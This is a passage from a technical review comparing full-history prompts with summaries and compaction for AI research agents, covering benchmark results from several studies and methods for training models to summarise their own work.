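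People can also use a record to correct the agent's summary. In a study of proteins in neurons, the team found the report after 8 cycles more coherent than the one after 35. They rewrote the titles and summaries of the earlier discoveries by hand, then generated a final report from the rewritten text and the records of all 35 cycles.

Such checks take a lot of expert time, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that reliably judges whether a claim is accurate, new and important. More detailed records don't by themselves make the checks faster. Gao and colleagues published over 232,000 agent events from Camyla's two runs, far too many to read, so a reviewer would have to start from a claim and trace it to the code and scores.

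## Measured comparisons of full history and compact state

Summaries, indexes and stored records take work to build, and an agent that re-reads its full history needs none of them. Testing whether they are worth the work requires running the same agent on the same tasks and changing only the contents of its prompt. Few published comparisons do this, and most use agents that fix software or answer questions rather than run experiments.

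### A full results log against a summary

Jabbarvaziri published the comparison closest to research in June 2026. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had 15 rounds to tune a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. It then had 40 rounds to speed up a deliberately slow piece of Python code. In one version, every prompt contained all past results. In the other, it contained a summary and recent messages. The table gives averages over three runs. (F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

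| | Tuning, all results | Tuning, summary | Code, all results | Code, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | F1 0.764 | F1 0.779 | 1.87 times faster | 1.91 times faster |
| Input tokens | 19,885 | 1,317 | 1,245,477 | 600,161 |
| Output tokens | 4,580 | 1,175 | 29,832 | 26,541 |
| Total tokens | 24,465 | 2,492 | 1,275,309 | 626,702 |

The "stateless" version starts a new conversation every round and pastes in each earlier setting and its score, or each earlier version of the code and its timing. This is not a transcript, because it leaves out the model's earlier reasoning and replies. Only the agent with the summary keeps some of the conversation, up to 20 messages. The experiment therefore compares a complete log of results with a summary plus recent messages, and a full transcript would have been longer than either.

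The tenfold saving on the tuning task looks too large. Over 15 calls, 1,317 input tokens is about 88 per call, which is too few even for the summary. The summary lists the last five settings, which alone would take 390 tokens if each took the 78 tokens the model wrote per call. The count probably covers only part of each prompt and omits the retained messages. If the software sent those messages, each later prompt contained about ten earlier exchanges of at least 166 tokens each, and the 15 calls used at least 17,000 input tokens. The total saving would then be at most a quarter.

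The count for the code task is more believable because its input per round rises at first and then levels off, as expected when a 20-message window fills up. But Jabbarvaziri estimated all the counts with an OpenAI tokenizer, so they are approximate for a Claude model.

Quality was similar on both tasks. Jabbarvaziri attributes the differences to noise, although on the tuning task the gap of 0.015 is larger than the spread within either version (0.006 and 0.004). The summary may have helped a little, but three runs are too few to tell. The code task was also an easy test of memory, because an agent that has already found nearly every improvement gains little from remembering what it tried. The best time in the paper's sample summary from round 25 was reached in round 6, and both versions stopped improving at about 1.9 times the original speed.

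The agent with the summary took 373 seconds to run on the tuning task, compared with 116. Jabbarvaziri attributes this to the overhead of a multi-turn conversation. The difference is about 17 seconds per round, which would hardly matter in a loop with five-minute experiments.

### Compaction on software and search tasks

Belcak and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in November 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The agent either kept its full history, compacted it whenever it passed a threshold, or compacted it after every action. The six sets of tasks covered fixing real software bugs (two sets), command-line work, answering questions that need several Wikipedia articles, customer service, and using software tools over many turns. None involved a scientific investigation.

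The compaction prompt covers much of what a research summary needs. It has a field for failed approaches that the agent should not repeat, another for checks the agent has run, and an instruction to separate observations from unverified ideas. The best summaries in early tests contained the task nearly word for word, the current plan, and whatever the remaining steps would need, rather than an even-handed account of the past.

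With thresholds between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most five of its 22 settings. The exception was the Wikipedia questions, where accuracy fell in all eight settings, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Those questions require the agent to combine facts from up to fifteen articles, which resembles weighing evidence from many experiments more than fixing one bug does.

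Belcak and colleagues tested compaction after every action on two of the sets, SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks). Their table reports only the best of the four thresholds, so the averages below come from their detailed results:

| Model and tasks | Full history | Best threshold | Average of four thresholds | After every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
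| Opus 4.5, software bugs | 70.0% | 74.8% | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, command line | 47.2% | 52.8% | 50.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, software bugs | 84.4% | 88.8% | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, command line | 87.6% | 88.8% | 86.5% | 84.3% |

The scores in the "best" column are biased upward because the team picked each threshold after seeing its score on the same tasks. With 89 tasks and a success rate near 50%, one score has a standard error of 5.3 points, about as large as Opus's best gain on the command line. The averages avoid the selection bias, and compaction is ahead by 1 to 3 points in three rows and behind by 1 point in the fourth.

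Many runs never compacted. At the threshold where GPT 5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on software bugs, it compacted an average of 0.4 times per task, so at least 60% of the tasks finished with their full history. Its gain of 22 tasks must come from the remaining tasks or from chance. Compacting after every action is a more severe test, with the typical prompt peaking at only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. In that test, Opus did at least as well as it did with its full history, and GPT scored 2 to 3 points lower.

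The cost savings are partly hypothetical. The team reports that compaction made Opus 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper and GPT 2.4 to 5.0 times cheaper. These figures assume that providers would charge less for short contexts, by a ratio the team measured on open models on rented hardware. Providers don't price tokens that way now. At list prices, compaction raised the cost of GPT 5.6 Sol in 21 of 22 settings, because it replaced cheap cached text with new input and extra output. Opus, which built up longer histories, became cheaper in 15 of 22 settings.

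Compaction worked less well for weaker models. On the software bugs, with a compaction threshold of 12,000 tokens, five open models that can run on a desktop machine all lost accuracy. Qwen 3.6 27B dropped from 68.6% to 65.0%, Step 3.7 Flash from 70.0% to 56.6%, and Qwen 3 Coder Next from 53.0% to 3.6%. Qwen 3 Coder Next writes so much at each step that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

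### A report rewritten at every step

The strongest result in favour of a compact state comes from web research. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers hard questions by searching and reading web pages. At each step, its prompt contains only the question, a report of the findings so far, and the last action with its result. The model replies with its reasoning, a new version of the report, and the next action. The software then builds the next prompt in the same form and discards everything else.

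Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to work this way. They trained a second agent on the same data but let its context grow, in a window of 64,000 tokens instead of 40,000. Across six sets of questions, the agent with the report averaged 49.1% and the agent with the growing context averaged 36.5%. The gap was 11.9 points on BrowseComp, which needs the most searching, and 16.2 points on SEAL-0.

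The 49.1% score came after a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward for correct answers). The agent with the report scored 45.5% before that stage, so the gap is at least 9 points with or without it. Part of the gap may come from better search habits rather than the shorter prompt. Replacing some of the growing-context agent's training data with runs from the other agent raised its score to 41.9%, although its context still grew.

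A test without training separates these causes better. With only the prompts changed, OpenAI's o3 scored 12.7 points higher on BrowseComp with the report than with a growing context, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 19.2 points higher. Both models are old, and newer ones may need the report less.

A fixed-size prompt also lets the agent run for more steps. On 200 BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of 2 steps to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048. (The paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%.) Most of the improvement came between 16 and 128 steps, and even with the highest limit the agent used only 80 steps on average.

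This agent rewrites its whole memory at every step, which badly damaged lessons in the puzzle experiments. Losing information matters less in this agent's task because each report serves a single question and lasts about 18 steps on average, and the web page is usually still available if the report loses a fact.

### Why a full history can do worse

The simplest reason is that an agent with a growing context has to stop when its window is full, while an agent that compacts can continue. This probably explains much of the gap in *IterResearch*, where the growing context could hold only 64,000 tokens of web pages.

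A second possible reason is that models use distant text less well. Belcak and colleagues report a large gap that may not be evidence of this, because much of the text seems never to have reached the model in the lower-scoring test. On BABILong, which hides short facts in very long books, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 94.0% when it searched the text with tools and 70.7% when it was meant to receive the whole text. In the second case it used an average of only 126,000 input tokens per question, while the texts average nearly 400,000.

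The tests on shorter documents are more informative. On sets of real documents averaging 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.5 scored 65% with everything in its prompt and 84% when it read selectively. GPT 5.6 Sol, the newer model, scored 82% and 83%. Even here the comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents with tools wrote about 3,000 tokens per question, while those with everything in the prompt answered almost immediately. On a third test, GPT 5.6 Sol had to list 32 numbers scattered through texts of up to 128,000 tokens. With the full text in its prompt, it scored 99.3% on average but got every number right in only 76.6% of cases.

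Recent models still miss details in long prompts, but less often than the older literature on "context rot" suggests. GPT-5.4 also lost little accuracy in the earlier test, when its prompt was heavily padded.

Old text in the prompt can also make the agent stay close to what it has already done. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models a list of past experiments and asked them to choose the next batch. The seven datasets covered proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. The models kept proposing candidates that differed only slightly from ones already in the prompt. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but for the reasoning models this intention was almost unrelated to how new the proposals were. Removing the history from the prompt made the models explore again, with mixed effects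 on their scores.

This is the best evidence that a full history can mislead a research agent. It doesn't clearly favour a summary, though, because a short list of the best candidates could attract the agent just as strongly. A summary would have to show which regions are still untested as well as which results were good.

Chen and colleagues add a third explanation, that early errors stay in a growing context and lead to further errors. This is plausible because a model tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text, but none of these experiments isolates the effect. The opposite happened with the Mastermind agents, whose written beliefs preserved mistakes that the full history would have helped to expose.

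Compaction still requires the model to process long text, because it has to read the history to summarise it. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured how the length of the history affected summaries by four older open models. As the history grew from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, the summary grew only from about 1,000 to 3,000, and asking for a "very detailed" summary made little difference. The content also became less predictable. When each model summarised the same text ten times, the similarity between the summaries, on a scale where 1 means the same content, was between 0.65 and 0.83 for 4,000 tokens and between 0.47 and 0.62 for 96,000.

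Compacting earlier gives the model less to read each time but requires more rewrites and more waiting. With Llama-3.1-8B, compaction took 62% of the total running time when it started at 16,000 tokens and 15% when it started at 96,000.

### Training a model to summarise its own work

An agent's performance depends a lot on the quality of its summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had one model fix software bugs and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The success rate was 49.0% with the weakest summariser and 55.5% with the strongest. The test had 200 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that training a model to write summaries could be worthwhile.

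It is hard to tell which summaries are good, so Li and colleagues base the reward only on whether the agent's final program is correct. The agent compacts its context up to three times during a task. Training makes everything the model wrote in a successful run more likely, including its summaries, and everything it wrote in a failed run less likely.

A second model, the critic, makes this more precise. It estimates from the text so far how likely the agent is to succeed, so a token earns credit only if the run turns out better than the critic expected. Compaction cuts the run into stretches, and if training treated each stretch separately, an early summary would seem to come just before the final result. Li and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the credit:

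credit = (γλ)^N × credit within the stretch

N is the number of tokens the model wrote after that stretch. γ is 1 and λ is slightly below 1, so early text earns less credit than text close to the result.

With GLM-4.5-Air, a model of 106 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training | Software bugs | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Full history only | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, no reward for summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
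| With compaction, reward for summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

All four versions compacted their contexts during the test. Practice at working from summaries produced most of the improvement on the software bugs, and rewarding the summaries themselves added 1.9 points. On the command-line tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from the reward. A smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, improved over its untrained version by 5.5 and 6.7 points on the two sets of tasks. The developers have since used the method to train GLM-5.2.

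The trained agent also beat one that trained and worked with 160,000 tokens of uncompacted history, which scored 64.0% and 22.1%. Some of the advantage may come from a larger token budget, since three compactions of an 80,000-token window allow up to 320,000 tokens of work, twice as much as the other agent had.

The least encouraging result for research is that training did little to help summaries preserve failed attempts. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Training raised the score for preserving the task's requirements from 3.67 to 4.00, but the score for preserving failures and rejected approaches rose only from 3.38 to 3.48. A reward for finishing one task does little to encourage recording failures that won't matter again before the task ends.

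*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, November 2026) rewards the summary more directly, on the principle that an agent should behave the same way with the summary as it would with the full history. After each compaction, the agent continues from the summary. The software then computes how probable each token of that continuation would have been if the model had seen the full history instead. The more these probabilities differ from those given the summary, the lower the summary's reward.

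Suppose the rate-law agent has to choose between measuring at a new concentration and refitting its curve. With the full history, it would measure with probability 0.9 and refit with probability 0.1. After a poor summary, both probabilities are 0.5. The measure of difference, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

If a better summary led to probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the difference would be only 0.01. RECAP adds up these differences over all the tokens the agent writes until the next compaction. It also uses them to train the agent's later actions towards what it would have done with the full history.

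The tests used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on web searches and software bugs:

| Version | Context | Web search | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 128,000 tokens, full history | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Untrained | 32,000 tokens, compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Rewarded for results only | 128,000 tokens, full history | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Rewarded for results only | 32,000 tokens, compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
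| RECAP | 32,000 tokens, compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Rewarding the summary alone lowered accuracy on web searches by 1.5 points and raised it on software tasks by 1.1. Training the later actions alone raised accuracy by 2.1 and 0.3 points, and doing both raised it by 4.6 and 4.3. Even then, the full history scored 4.4 points higher on software tasks. It also scored 1 point higher on web searches, but that difference is well within the variation between runs.

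Jiang and colleagues use the full history as the teacher, so their method would also preserve any bad habits that the history causes, such as staying close to old candidates. Their reward for a summary, like Slipstream's check, covers only a limited period, in this case up to the next compaction, so it can fail to penalize a summary that omits a rejected law that matters later.

### Do agents use their results at all?

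A comparison of memory formats means little if the agent ignores its memory. A model may already know that certain settings usually work well, and propose them regardless of the experimental results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (September 2025) replaced real results with random ones and found that the models' choices were no worse, which suggests that they relied on prior knowledge.

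Later work with stronger models found the opposite. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports 800 runs of an agent that searched for genes whose alteration changes the appearance of cells. The data came from Cell Painting, which stains parts of cells with dyes and photographs them. In each round the agent proposed genes. One version received feedback on which genes were hits, and another relied only on knowledge from the model's training.

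Feedback raised the number of discoveries by 53.4% on average. To check that the agent was learning from the results and not just benefiting from a longer prompt, Wainrib and colleagues shuffled the hit and miss labels among the genes, and the gain disappeared.

With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only 0.8 more hits, which could be chance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 11.0 more. Sonnet 4.5 also invented 33% to 45% of the genes it named, compared with 3% to 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Wainrib and colleagues conclude that agents learn from feedback only once the model is capable enough.

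Two other recent studies also found that current models respond to results. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a model choose settings for adapting neural networks that solve physics equations. Swapping the scores among past settings changed the next proposal in every case tested, while rewording the same information had no comparable effect. The model's first choice, made before it saw any score, was already close to the best that random search found. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that feedback helped every family of models it tested on gene-editing screens. A system trained specifically to learn from such feedback gained more and did better.

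Akke and colleagues found that their models changed beliefs more than new data justified, especially after the first batch. No arrangement of the models clearly beat the average statistical method across the seven datasets.

None of these studies compares a summary with a transcript, but shuffled labels would be a useful addition to any study that does. Jabbarvaziri didn't test a version with shuffled results or one without memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been able to choose good settings for the tuning program without any memory, in which case both versions would have scored about the same whatever their prompts contained.

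### Why the results disagree

The table lists the main comparisons, including Min and Chen's tests on everyday and office apps and Gao and colleagues' test of Camyla's memory. Differences are in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Comparison | Runs experiments? | Compact state against full history | Room to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbarvaziri | Yes | About equal | Same number of rounds |
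| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Four wins in five, against two with raw logs | Not controlled |
| Belcak and colleagues | No | −3.7 to +5.6 | More for the compact state, in a few long runs |
| Chen and colleagues | No | +12.6 | Much more for the compact state |
| Li and colleagues | No | +2.4 and +4.1 | Up to twice as much for the compact state |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | −1.0 and −4.4 | Equal, 128,000 tokens |
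| Min and Chen | No | −10.5 to +2.1 | Tasks short enough for the full history |

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from whether the agent with the full history had enough context to keep working. The advantage of compact state is clearest where it let the agent continue after a full history would have filled the context window. Where both agents could do the same amount of work, the results were usually level or favoured the full history. One exception is Opus 4.5, which gained an average of 3.4 points from compaction on the command-line tasks, although none of its full histories there exceeded 130,000 tokens of its 200,000-token window. Another is the household agent trained to work from a written belief.

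A tight context budget can increase losses, but it does not always do so. Min and Chen used very small budgets and saw some of the largest losses, while customer-service agents in Belcak and colleagues' tests lost at most half a point at 6,000 tokens.

Omissions from a compact state do less harm when the agent can recover the missing information from files or another source. An agent that fixes software can reopen the program and rerun its tests, and a web agent can search for a page again. The models that played games from a written belief could not recover what was left out, and their performance fell much more. A research agent falls between these cases, and how much it can recover depends on whether the software stored its measurements.

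Model strength affects results with both compact state and full history. Weak models write poor summaries and waste small contexts, as Qwen 3 Coder Next did, but they also make poor use of long histories and experimental feedback. A comparison made with one model may therefore not hold for another. Experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, consecutive versions of the same model, led to opposite conclusions about whether feedback helps.

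Only the first two rows of the table involve agents that run experiments. Karimi and colleagues' cloud-copying test also involved running experiments, and a single agent found cheaper designs in it when it summarised its older context. In these three comparisons, compact memory either did better or made no difference. The tasks were tuning, code and model design, where the agent can measure a candidate again when needed and an old result becomes less useful once a better design appears.

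Discovering a law is different because an agent may need a measurement from round 3 to decide between two hypotheses in round 200. None of these comparisons includes such a case. A test would need a task in which an early rejection of a hypothesis turns out to be wrong, or an early measurement becomes necessary, long after the summary has replaced the original text.
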